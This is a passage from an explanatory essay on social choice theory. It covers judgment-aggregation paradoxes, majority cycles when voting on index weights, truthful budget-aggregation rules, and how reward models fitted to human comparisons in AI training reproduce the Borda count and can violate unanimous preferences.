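| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | ? |

Majorities accept all three premises, so the law seems to require damages. Yet every judge thinks the defendant owes nothing.

A stricter voting rule solves this case. If a premise needs the support of more than two-thirds of the judges to pass, then fewer than a third reject each premise that passes. So when all three premises pass, at least one judge must accept all of them and support damages.

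Stricter rules don't help when a policy has to meet some criteria but not all. Suppose a society adopts any policy that passes at least three of four tests: raising income, improving health, cutting pollution and reducing inequality. A third of citizens expect a proposal to pass only on income and health, another third only on health and pollution, and the rest only on income and pollution. Everyone therefore thinks the proposal should be rejected. But when citizens vote on each test separately, two-thirds pass it on income, two-thirds on health and two-thirds on pollution, so the society adopts it.

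Requiring three-quarters support for each test would block that policy but cause the opposite mistake. Suppose half the citizens think a proposal fails only on income, while the other half think it fails only on health. Everyone thinks it passes three tests and should become law. But only half think it passes on income and only half on health, so it officially passes just two tests and society rejects it.

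Nehring proves that no choice of thresholds avoids both mistakes. If there are four or more criteria, and a decision requires more than one of them but not all, then every non-dictatorial rule for voting on each criterion separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous view of the decision. He assumes that people may hold any combination of judgments, that extra support for a criterion never counts against it, and that unanimous judgments on a criterion stand. When a decision requires two criteria out of three, however, majority voting on the criteria never overturns a unanimous view of the decision.

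A society can protect unanimity by giving up independent votes on the criteria. Nehring describes a rule that considers every consistent set of answers, including the final decision, and picks the set whose least popular answer has the most support. But the official answer on health might then change because people changed their minds about income.

The same conflict can arise with probabilities. Two partners are considering an investment that will return ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so they should invest only if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so both put the chance of success at 9%. If they average their probabilities for each event, they get 0.5 and 0.5, which implies a 25% chance of success, and they should invest. Betting on the final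 outcome would avoid this, because neither partner would pay more than 9 cents for an asset that is worth a dollar if the investment succeeds. Futarchy has this advantage because its traders bet on the whole welfare measure.

### Self-interest and responsibility

Nehring thinks the partners should reject the investment because they have a shared self-interest in it. The money is theirs, and they arguably have a right to make their own mistakes, even if their estimates are unreasonable. His answer changes if the two are trustees investing for a child. They then have a shared responsibility, and their own preferences about the investment do not count. Their estimates matter only as evidence about the two events, and the combined evidence may favour an investment that neither would make alone. Nehring assumes that each already knows the other's estimates, so hidden information does not explain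 the difference.

Ann and Bob can use this argument to reply to Mongin. The welfare at risk is their own, so a government that overrules them needs a better reason than the fact that one of them must be wrong. The government could reasonably let them bet privately on oil prices while refusing to turn the bet into public policy.

Citizens who vote on national policy often decide both for themselves and for others. When they vote on a carbon tax, their own wages may be at stake, but they are also deciding for children and people not yet born. Nehring leaves open how to handle such mixed cases.

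### One objective for several areas of policy

Even when the effects of policies are certain, an objective can win a majority vote while most voters oppose each of the policies it leads to. This is a version of the Ostrogorski paradox. Suppose five citizens must choose between maximising income and maximising health, and the two objectives lead to different policies on transport, housing and schools. For each area, the table shows which objective leads to the policy each citizen prefers. Everyone votes for the objective that gives them their preferred policy in more areas.

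| | Transport | Housing | Schools | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | income | income | health | income |
| Citizen 2 | income | health | income | income |
| Citizen 3 | health | income | income | income |
| Citizens 4 and 5 | health | health | health | health |
| Majority | health | health | health | income |

Income wins by three votes to two, although in every area three of the five citizens prefer the policy that maximising health would bring. Citizens 4 and 5 favour health in all three areas, but a single vote on the objective gives them no more influence than citizens who favour income in only two.

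The society could instead vote on the objective for each area separately, which would select health in all three. If its members had other preferences, it might select health for transport and income for housing. It might then spend heavily to save a year of life on the roads but refuse to repair damp homes, which would save a year of life for less money. A single objective rules out this inconsistency, but in every area a majority may dislike the result.

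## Whether citizens can set the weights of an index

Citizens can set the weights of an index, but once it has three or more metrics, majority voting seldom settles on one set of weights. With two metrics, the possible weights lie on a line, and the median voter's choice beats every other when preferences are single-peaked. With three metrics, voters must choose two numbers, and usually no proposal is the median in every direction. Other procedures always produce an answer, and some give people little reason to misreport what they want, but they sacrifice some fairness or efficiency, or leave important choices to officials.

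### Why metrics need exchange rates

Suppose a city compares three policies and knows only how they rank on each metric.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | P | Q | R |
| Health | Q | R | P |
| Environment | R | P | Q |

Three metrics can rank options P, Q and R so that P is better than Q on two of them, Q is better than R on two, and R is better than P on two. This is Condorcet's cycle with metrics in place of voters. Arrow's theorem also carries over, so any rule that meets his other conditions has a dictator, here a single metric whose ranking overrides all the rest. Arrow and H. Raynaud applied the framework to industrial decisions in a 1986 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

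Kenneth May had already applied it to the choices of a single person in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). Experiments had found that people who compare options two at a time often have circular preferences, and May argued that we should expect this when they judge by many criteria. Someone who prefers whichever policy is better on more metrics will prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. A citizen who thinks this way has no weights to report in a vote on weights.

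The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to using Arrow's theorem for moral values. Arrow wanted a rule that could handle any rankings because voters might want anything, but a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way. The same is true of a metric once the forecasts are fixed. If the hospital would save more lives than the motorway, a health metric must rank the hospital higher. However, a city that adopts an index will also use it for policies not yet proposed, and the next three may produce different rankings. The objection is therefore stronger for a single decision than for an index in regular use. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a related way to avoid Arrow's result in benchmarks that combine several metrics. If the rankings always follow certain patterns, a majority vote among the metrics can give a consistent result.

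Metrics usually provide more than rankings, since we can measure income in dollars and health in years, but these quantities do not help unless we can compare them with each other. Sen showed that strength of preference has a similar limitation, because it does not help unless we can compare it between people. Suppose a policy would raise median income by $1,000 a year and lower healthy life expectancy by 0.4 years. The policy is an improvement if a healthy year is worth $2,000 of median income, since the health loss comes to $800, but not if a healthy year is worth $4,000, since the loss is then $1,600.

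The weights and scales together set these exchange rates. Suppose an index gives income and health equal weights. It scores income from 0 at $20,000 to 1 at $60,000, and health from 0 at 60 years to 1 at 80 years. An extra $40,000 then counts as much as an extra 20 years, so a year is worth $2,000. If statisticians extend the top of the income scale to $100,000, a year is worth $4,000, and the policy that passed before now fails, even though the weights are still equal. Citizens who vote on weights therefore need to know the scales to know which exchange rates they are choosing.

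Multiplying the metrics instead of adding them avoids the problem of units, as it did for the power grid, but still requires weights. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) points out that multiplying powers of the metrics gives the same order as a weighted sum of their logarithms, with the powers as the weights. The paper argues that the United Nations ranking it examines needs a justification for its weights, and proposes methods that use only rankings, but these face Arrow's problem again.

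The formula also determines how far a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) classifies methods partly on this basis. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for income and 0.1 for health, and another scores 0.5 for both. The ordinary average is 0.5 for each policy, so high income fully makes up for poor health. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so high income only partly makes up for poor health. If the index is the lower of the two scores, the first policy gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.5, so high income doesn't make up for poor health at all. Even if citizens agree on the weights, someone still has to choose between these formulas.

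### Three voters who each want one metric

Suppose the scales and the formula are settled, and three voters must choose the weights on income, health and environment. Each voter wants all the weight on a different one of the three.

Taking the median weight for each metric separately works for two metrics but fails here. The desired weights on income are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0. The medians for health and environment are also 0, so the index would give no weight to any metric.

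Majority voting produces a cycle if each voter prefers whichever weights are closer to their own, with distance measured as the sum of the gaps between the weights on the three metrics. For these voters, that means wanting as much weight as possible on their favourite metric.

| Proposal | Income | Health | Environment | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | C |
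| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | A |

The health and environment voters prefer B to A because it raises the weight on health from 0.5 to 0.6 and the weight on the environment from 0 to 0.4. The income and environment voters prefer C to B, and the income and health voters prefer A to C, which completes a cycle. Measuring straight-line distance gives the same cycle. A also beats equal weights, because it raises the weights on income and health from a third to a half.

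Two successive votes can move the index from equal weights to an extreme result. After A has replaced equal weights, someone can propose 0.98 for income and 0.01 each for health and environment. The income voter accepts, and so does the environment voter, because the weight on environment rises from 0 to 0.01. The index is now almost entirely about income, although two of the three voters prefer equal weights.

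### Plott's conditions and McKelvey's theorem

Such extreme views are unusual, but moderate views alone do not solve the problem. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a proposal can survive every majority vote, a result summarised in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980). Suppose the number of voters is finite, their satisfaction changes smoothly as the proposal changes, and at most one of them likes the proposal best. Then no small change can beat it if and only if all the other voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions.

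Five voters who judge weights by straight-line distance illustrate how delicate this is.

| | Income | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Voter 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Voter 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Voter 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Voter 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Voter 1's weights beat every alternative. Of voters 2 and 3, one wants more weight on income and the other wants less, and voters 4 and 5 are opposed in the same way over health and environment. Any change that pleases one member of a pair displeases the other, and voter 1 opposes every change. But if voter 5 moves 0.05 of the weight from health to income, and so wants 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, voters 4 and 5 no longer want exactly opposite changes. A proposal of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 then beats voter 1's weights by three votes to two.

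A large electorate needs the same kind of balance. McKelvey and colleagues extend Plott's result to a continuous spread of opinion and conclude that a stable proposal would still be rare. However, they point out that exact balance is unnecessary when several people want the same thing. Suppose two voters who want equal weights join the three who each want one metric. Any other set of weights is better for at most two of the original three, so equal weights win every vote by at least three to two. Equal weights are an obvious compromise, so many real voters may well favour them.

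Without such a cluster or an exact balance, majority cycles can extend almost everywhere. McKelvey showed in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that when there are at least two numbers to choose, a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two proposals. He assumed only that people's satisfaction varies continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at a proposal that everyone likes less than some alternative. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) describes this as an opportunity for agenda manipulation, because whoever chooses the intermediate proposals can steer the vote.

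### What McKelvey's theorem does not predict

McKelvey's theorem shows that a chain of votes exists, but it does not imply that a real electorate will follow one. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what someone would need to lead voters along such a chain. The person must know everyone's preferences and be free to introduce as many proposals as the chain requires. Voters must support even tiny improvements and not look ahead to where the votes are leading.

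The chain may also be very long. Feld and colleagues measure the difficulty with a circle called the yolk. A median line is any line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line. If all the median lines cross at one point, the yolk shrinks to that point, and no other point can beat that one. A larger yolk means that opinion is further from the balance that Plott described.

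Suppose the yolk has radius *r* and voters judge by straight-line distance. A proposal that is more than 2*r* further from the yolk's centre than the current weights will lose to them. After *k* votes, the weights can therefore be at most 2*kr* further from the centre than they were at the start. If *r* is 0.02, moving the weights a distance of 0.4 from the centre takes at least ten votes, and the proposals must alternate between opposite sides of the range of opinion, moving further out each time. Some of these proposals may be impossible because weights cannot be negative. By contrast, two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre than the current weights.

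Ordinary parliamentary procedure can limit the movement further. Anglo-American parliaments normally include the status quo in the final vote, so new weights can win only by beating the current ones directly. The result is therefore at most 2*r* further out than the current weights, however many amendments come first.

For the three voters who each want one metric, the yolk is the largest circle inside the triangle of possible weights. It covers about 60% of the triangle, so majority rule is chaotic for them. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most electorates and think it probably shrinks as the number of voters grows. If they are right, the weights chosen by vote would usually stay in a central region, even though no proposal in that region could beat all the others.

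Central tendencies offer less protection when one person can keep making proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies an agenda setter who chooses each new proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Suppose that, from any policy except their favourite, the setter can find a change that both they and a majority prefer. With a finite list of policies and no ties, the setter generally gets their favourite, even if voters foresee the later proposals. A society that votes on weights should therefore limit the number of votes and avoid giving one official the sole right to propose changes.

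### The average voter's weights

Requiring more than a simple majority can also make weights more stable. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) notes that cycles remain possible under any requirement short of unanimity if people may have any preferences, but shows that a 64% requirement eliminates cycles when people's attitudes are similar enough. The result assumes limits on both individual preferences and how preferences are spread across the population. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no rival can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite.

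The 64% figure comes from geometry. When people judge weights by their straight-line distance from their own favourite, the favourites of a rival's supporters all lie on one side of a straight line halfway between the rival and the current proposal. The current proposal lies on the other side. If it is the average of everyone's favourite weights, the rival's support cannot exceed the largest share of voters that a straight line can separate from that average.

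Suppose voters' favourite weights are spread evenly over the triangle of possible weights on three metrics. The average is then a third on each metric. The most unequal straight cut through this point runs parallel to one side of the triangle. It leaves a smaller triangle at the opposite corner, with sides two-thirds as long as the original's and therefore four-ninths of its area. The other piece contains five-ninths of the voters, or about 56%, and no rival to equal weights can win a larger share.

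With *m* metrics, the corresponding limit is 1 − ((*m* − 1)/*m*)^(*m* − 1). It is 58% for four metrics and 61% for eleven, and it approaches 1 − 1/*e* (about 63.2%) as *m* grows. A 64% requirement is therefore enough however many metrics the index has. The 63.2% ceiling also applies when opinion is unevenly spread, provided that the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a bell curve. Roughly, this requires opinion to be thickest in one region and to thin out steadily around it.

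An electorate divided into separate camps does not meet this condition. If three equal groups each want all the weight on a different metric, the average is again equal weights, but a proposal to drop one metric and split its weight between the other two beats equal weights with two-thirds of the vote. With ten such groups and ten metrics, dropping one metric wins 90%. The 64% result is therefore more useful where citizens disagree by degree about the weights than where they have organised around single causes.

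A 64% requirement also protects weights other than the average. If the average can never lose by more than 56% to 44%, many weights near it can't lose by 64% either. A society that wants the average itself therefore has to ask people for their weights and calculate it, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

### Dividing weight like a budget

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to divide public money between projects. A vote on weights divides a total of one between metrics, so their results apply directly. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues look for rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting the division they want. They assume that people judge a result by how far each project's share is from the share they proposed, added up over all projects.

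One such rule chooses the division that minimises the total of everyone's gaps, but it heavily favours majorities. If 100 people want all the weight on income and 99 want it all on health, income gets everything. Freeman and colleagues therefore also want the rule to be proportional. When each person wants all the weight on one metric, each metric's weight should equal its share of supporters, so income should get 100/199 and health 99/199.

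The "independent markets" rule achieves this by adding phantom voters, as Moulin did, but it lets the phantoms' reports move. With *n* real voters there are *n* + 1 phantoms. Suppose three voters report these weights.

| | Income | Health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The medians sum to 1.1, so they cannot serve as weights. The rule proceeds as follows:

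1. Place the four phantoms at 0 on every metric.
2. Raise them together so that they stay evenly spaced, at 0, *s*, 2*s* and 3*s*. (A phantom that reaches 1 stops there.)
3. For each metric, find the median of the seven numbers, three from voters and four from phantoms.
4. Stop when the three medians sum to one.

When *s* is 0.1, the medians are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. When *s* is 0.3, they sum to 1.3. When *s* is 0.2, the phantoms are at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The seven numbers for income are then 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so their median is 0.4. The medians for health and environment are 0.4 and 0.2, so the three medians sum to 1 and become the weights.

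A simpler method gives the same result. Each voter gets one credit per metric and can spend any part of it on that metric. The weights are proportional to the credits that each metric receives. Voters do best by spending the full credit on metrics that would otherwise get less weight than they want, and nothing on those that would get more. Here voter 1 spends full credits on health and environment, voter 2 on income and health, and voter 3 only on income. Income and health receive 2 credits each and environment receives 1, which again gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Freeman and colleagues prove that this game always has one equilibrium result, which matches that of the rule with phantoms.

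For the three voters who each want one metric, the rule gives each metric a third of the weight. Each metric's reports are 1, 0 and 0, so its median is the second-lowest phantom, *s*, and the phantoms stop when 3*s* = 1.

Voters can't gain by lying. Suppose voter 1 reports 0, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, to get more weight on environment. If the phantoms stayed where they were, health would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and nothing else would change, which would take the result 0.2 further from what voter 1 wants. The weights would then sum to only 0.8, so the phantoms rise until *s* is 0.25, and the result is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. This rise moves the weights by a total of 0.2, so at best it could undo the harm. But half of the movement goes to income, which voter 1 wants to have no weight, and the total gap between the result and what voter 1 wants grows from 0.8 to 1. The general proof follows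 the same steps. With the phantoms fixed, a false report can only push each median away from what the voter wants, and the movement of the phantoms can at most undo that harm.

The rule can be inefficient, meaning that it can miss improvements nobody would oppose. In the example, moving 0.1 of the weight from environment to health would give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Voter 2 would be better off, and the total gaps of voters 1 and 3 would stay the same. Freeman and colleagues prove that only one rule based on moving phantoms never misses such improvements. It minimises total gaps and breaks ties in favour of more even divisions, so it is not proportional. A society that uses this family of rules therefore has to choose between efficiency and proportionality.

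Truthful rules outside the moving-phantom family do not offer more fairness in the worst case. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) settled an open question by showing that such rules exist. It also showed that the known limits on how close a moving-phantom rule can stay to a fair division apply to every truthful rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds continuously to reports. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) builds on moving phantoms to study budgets in whole units, as weights would be if they had to be whole percentages.

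For an index, the weakest part of this research is the assumption that people always prefer a result closer to their ideal weights. Citizens care about weights largely because of the policies they lead to, and a small change in weights can change which policy is chosen. A citizen who wants a weight of 0.5 on health might prefer a result of 0.3 to one of 0.4 if the hospital they want would be chosen at 0.3 but not at 0.4. The proof that citizens do best by reporting their preferences honestly does not cover this case. The proof is more convincing when the index will guide many decisions that nobody can yet foresee, because it is then reasonable for citizens to want weights close to their ideal.

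### Small steps from current policy

Instead of choosing a full set of weights, a society could ask which small policy changes would make people better off. *Aggregating Local Preferences to Guide Marginal Policy Adjustments* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a procedure for this. A government agency uses surveys to estimate how small policy changes affect different groups' well-being. For each group, it calculates a one-unit change in the direction that would help that group most, then adds up these changes in proportion to the groups' sizes.

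In their example, Old people are two-fifths of the population and Young people three-fifths. The two policies are the federal tax on spirits and spending on national parks. The agency estimates these effects on each group's well-being score.

| | Tax up by $1 per proof gallon | Parks budget up by $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −2 |
| Young | −3 | +3 |

The agency must first decide what counts as one unit of change in each policy, because dollars per gallon and millions of dollars are not comparable. Here it chooses $1.25 per gallon for the tax and $125 million for parks. One unit of tax raises the Old group's score by 3.75, and one unit of parks spending lowers it by 2.5, so the best direction for the Old is (3.75, −2.5). Dividing this by its length, √(3.75² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.51, gives a pull of length one, (0.83, −0.55). The same calculation for the Young turns (−3.75, 3.75) into (−0.71,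 0.71).

The agency then weights each pull by population and adds them:

- The change in tax is 0.4 × 0.83 − 0.6 × 0.71, or about −0.09 units.
- The change in parks spending is −0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.20 units.

Converted back into dollars, this is a tax cut of about $0.11 per gallon and about $25 million more for parks.

If the tax were the only policy, the procedure would just count the people on each side. The Young outnumber the Old by 60% to 40%, so the tax would fall by a fifth of a unit, or $0.25. With two policies the cut is smaller, because the Old care more about the tax than about parks and use more of their influence on it. The procedure can therefore reflect which issues matter most to each group without comparing one group's scores with another's. *Aggregating Subjective Well-Being for Marginal Policy Adjustments*, an earlier draft by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues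 (2012), explains that this violates Arrow's independence condition, since adding a second policy can change the outcome for the first.

A group gains nothing by exaggerating how strongly it feels. If the Old reported effects ten times as large, their pull would have the same direction and still have a length of one. Misreporting the direction would not help them either if their preferences between the policies stayed constant over a small step. In reality those preferences shift slightly as policy moves, so the Old may gain something by misreporting, but as the step gets smaller, that gain shrinks much faster than the step does. Benjamin and colleagues call this property "first-order strategy-proof".

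The drawback is that policy moves slowly when people disagree. In the example, the combined step is about 0.22 units long, compared with one unit under full agreement. The agency could stretch every step to full length, but groups would then have an incentive to misreport their preferences. But disagreement on one issue does not block progress on others. If some direction of change would benefit every group, policy will move at least partly in that direction.

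The method's results depend on the units the agency chooses. If one unit of parks spending were $250 million instead of $125 million, the same survey answers would lead to about $54 million more for parks, and the tax cut would shrink to less than 4 cents. In other cases, changing the units can turn a cut into an increase. Benjamin and colleagues think this may be the biggest practical limitation, because a government could pick units that produce the result it wants. They recommend letting an independent, non-political agency choose the units. Citizens could also vote on the units, but they would then face the problem of setting weights again.

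A society could use the same procedure to adjust the weights of an index. If three equal groups each wanted a different metric, their adjustments would cancel out, and weights that started equal would stay equal. More generally, if everyone judges weights by their straight-line distance from the weights they prefer, each small step reduces the total distance between the index's weights and people's preferred weights. The weights then settle rather than cycle.

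With other kinds of preferences, repeated use may never settle on one policy. Benjamin and colleagues report in a draft that their preliminary analysis suggests policy could, in some circumstances, cycle endlessly even if everyone answers honestly. The steps would then not be approaching any collective objective. They compare this to the cycles of ordinary voting, which the public seems willing to tolerate. They add that the cycles would be small on issues where citizens are almost evenly divided, and would not prevent large changes where most people agree.

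## Whether an objective fitted to people's comparisons represents them

An objective fitted to people's comparisons represents those people well when they mostly agree. When they disagree, fitting combines their comparisons by a rule close to the Borda count, which they did not choose. AI developers already build objectives this way, so researchers know far more about this method than about Hanson's proposal to fit a welfare function to random citizens' choices, which rests on the same idea.

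In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, so nobody has to explain what makes an answer good. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives every answer a score. They then train an AI system to produce answers with high scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This chance depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.69 gives 67% and 2.2 gives 90%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If every option has its own score, the best fit predicts the same number of wins for each option as it had in the recorded comparisons.

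Suppose the three equal groups whose preferences formed a majority cycle compare income, health and environment, and each pair comes up equally often. Income wins two-thirds of its comparisons with health and one-third of those with environment, so it wins half overall, as do health and environment. The model fits these totals by giving all three equal scores, as it would for a population with no preferences. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, although one option in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

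The model also doesn't fit the preferences of the nine citizens for whom plurality, the run-off and Condorcet's method chose differently, even though their majority preferences had no cycle. If they compare each pair equally often, health gets a score of 0.45, and income and environment both get 0.

| | Share in the data | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Health over income | 56% | 61% |
| Health over environment | 67% | 61% |
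| Environment over income | 56% | 50% |

Health comes first and the other two tie, which is the Borda order.

The order can change if citizens compare some pairs more often than others. If they never compared environment with income, income would come second, because it does better against health than environment does. If they never compared income with health, environment would come second. Whoever picks the pairs therefore has some influence over the objective.

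Training can then make the system give a modestly preferred answer almost every time. Developers usually penalise the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained system gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*k* × score), where *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the example, people prefer the leading answer to either rival in 61% of comparisons. If the system originally gave the three answers equally often, then with the example's scores the trained system gives the leading answer 44% of the time when *k* is 1 and 98% of the time when *k* is 10.

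### The Borda count in the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) pointed out that this kind of training ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results and gives a short proof that the rankings match. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. All the options face the same mix of opponents, so an option with a higher score has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins. The Borda count ranks options by their total wins against all opponents, so it gives the same order. The proof assumes that the developers know the true share of people who prefer each option in every pair, and that each option can have any score.

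Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to AI training. The theorem implies that developers must give up at least one of its conditions, but it doesn't identify which one they have already given up. Because a fitted objective follows the Borda count, developers who use one have given up independence.

Giving up independence may be reasonable, as defenders of the Borda count believed. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority likes best. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. Some replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model, and the scores then rank answers by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in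 *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on social choice theory when people's feedback conflicts. Doing so would at least make the choice of rule deliberate.

Even a good rule represents only the people whose judgments go into it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if developers pool judgments from an unrepresentative group of contractors, they are not optimising society's preferences.

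### Near-copies

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose three of five people prefer answer B to answer A, and someone adds A′, a slightly worse paraphrase of A. The two people who prefer A rank the answers A, A′, B, and the other three rank them B, A, A′. A now has seven wins, five against A′ and two against B, while B has six, three against each of the other two answers. The reward model therefore puts A first, even though B is the first choice of three of the five people and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

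This matters for AI training because language models usually write the answers that people compare, and they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, so that adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. But someone has to decide how to measure closeness, and that choice can change the scores.

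### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda count meets the Pareto condition, but a practical reward model may not. A reward model must score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the answers instead of fitting a separate score for each one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that with Bradley–Terry fitting, and a broad family of similar methods, the model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

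A version of their counterexample has six answers with two features, which we can call detail and warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Three-quarters of people like detail but care three times as much about warmth, so they rank the answers in the order of the table. The rest care only about avoiding detail, so they rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

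The best-fitting weights are about 0.75 for detail and 0.01 for warmth. C scores 0 and C′ scores about −0.0075, so the model ranks C above C′. These weights come mainly from the comparisons between A, B and C, where the differences are large. C and C′ are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The model predicts that 49.8% of people will prefer C′, but all of them do.

Overruling the two groups' shared preference for C′ is harder to justify than overruling the citizens who wanted a bridge because they made opposite predictions about it. The two groups also agree for opposite reasons, so one could call their agreement spurious too. But they disagree about values rather than forecasts, and nobody is mistaken about what they will get.

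Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids the problem. It first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then chooses among the remaining rankings that some linear model can produce, putting first the answer that beats the most rivals in majority votes and filling the other places in the same way. The researchers stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing systems. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting in tests on both synthetic and real data.

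### How likely cycles are

A reward model can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties or cycles, some set of scores always puts the majority's choice higher. Bradley–Terry fitting may not find those scores, as the example of the five people and the near-copy shows.

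They also estimate how often cycles occur. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. With *n* answers and at least three people, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂*n*), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This bound holds if every ranking is equally likely, and also if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

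Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their theorem describes a fixed number of people judging an ever-growing list of answers. If the list stays the same while the number of people grows, majorities in their second model will prefer the more popular of any two answers, and cycles will disappear unless some answers are equally popular. The theorem also assumes that people's rankings are independent draws from one distribution, whereas shared ideologies seem to prevent most cycles in elections. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect cycles when a few people judge many similar answers, but a weaker reason to expect them when a large population chooses between a few national goals.

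Real preference data are less dramatic. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cyclic patterns in 15,001 of these votes, covering 74 pairs of models. Chance alone can create such patterns, so the test compares the real votes with 2,000 sets simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce cyclic patterns, according to the paper.

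*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena votes violate the assumption that each model has a single score. However, methods that allow for cycles predict new votes hardly any better. The assumption can also fail without a cycle, as it does for the nine citizens' preferences. Arena votes compare whole AI models over many prompts, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge answers to one controversial question.

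### How far average satisfaction can fall

Even without cycles, comparisons may not show how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction a system could achieve to the average it does achieve. They assume that each person's satisfaction with each answer is a number between 0 and 1, comparable between people. They also assume that people sometimes choose the answer they like less, but less often when the difference is large. In their main illustration, a person picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time.

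Comparisons then contain some information about strength of preference, but not always enough to identify the answer with the highest average satisfaction. Suppose 19% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 81% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. When A is compared with another answer, the minority choose A 99% of the time, and the majority, whose preference is weaker, choose the other answer only 61% of the time. Overall, every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons. A gives an average satisfaction of 0.19 and each of the others gives 0.08, but the win rates would be the same if another answer were in A's place.

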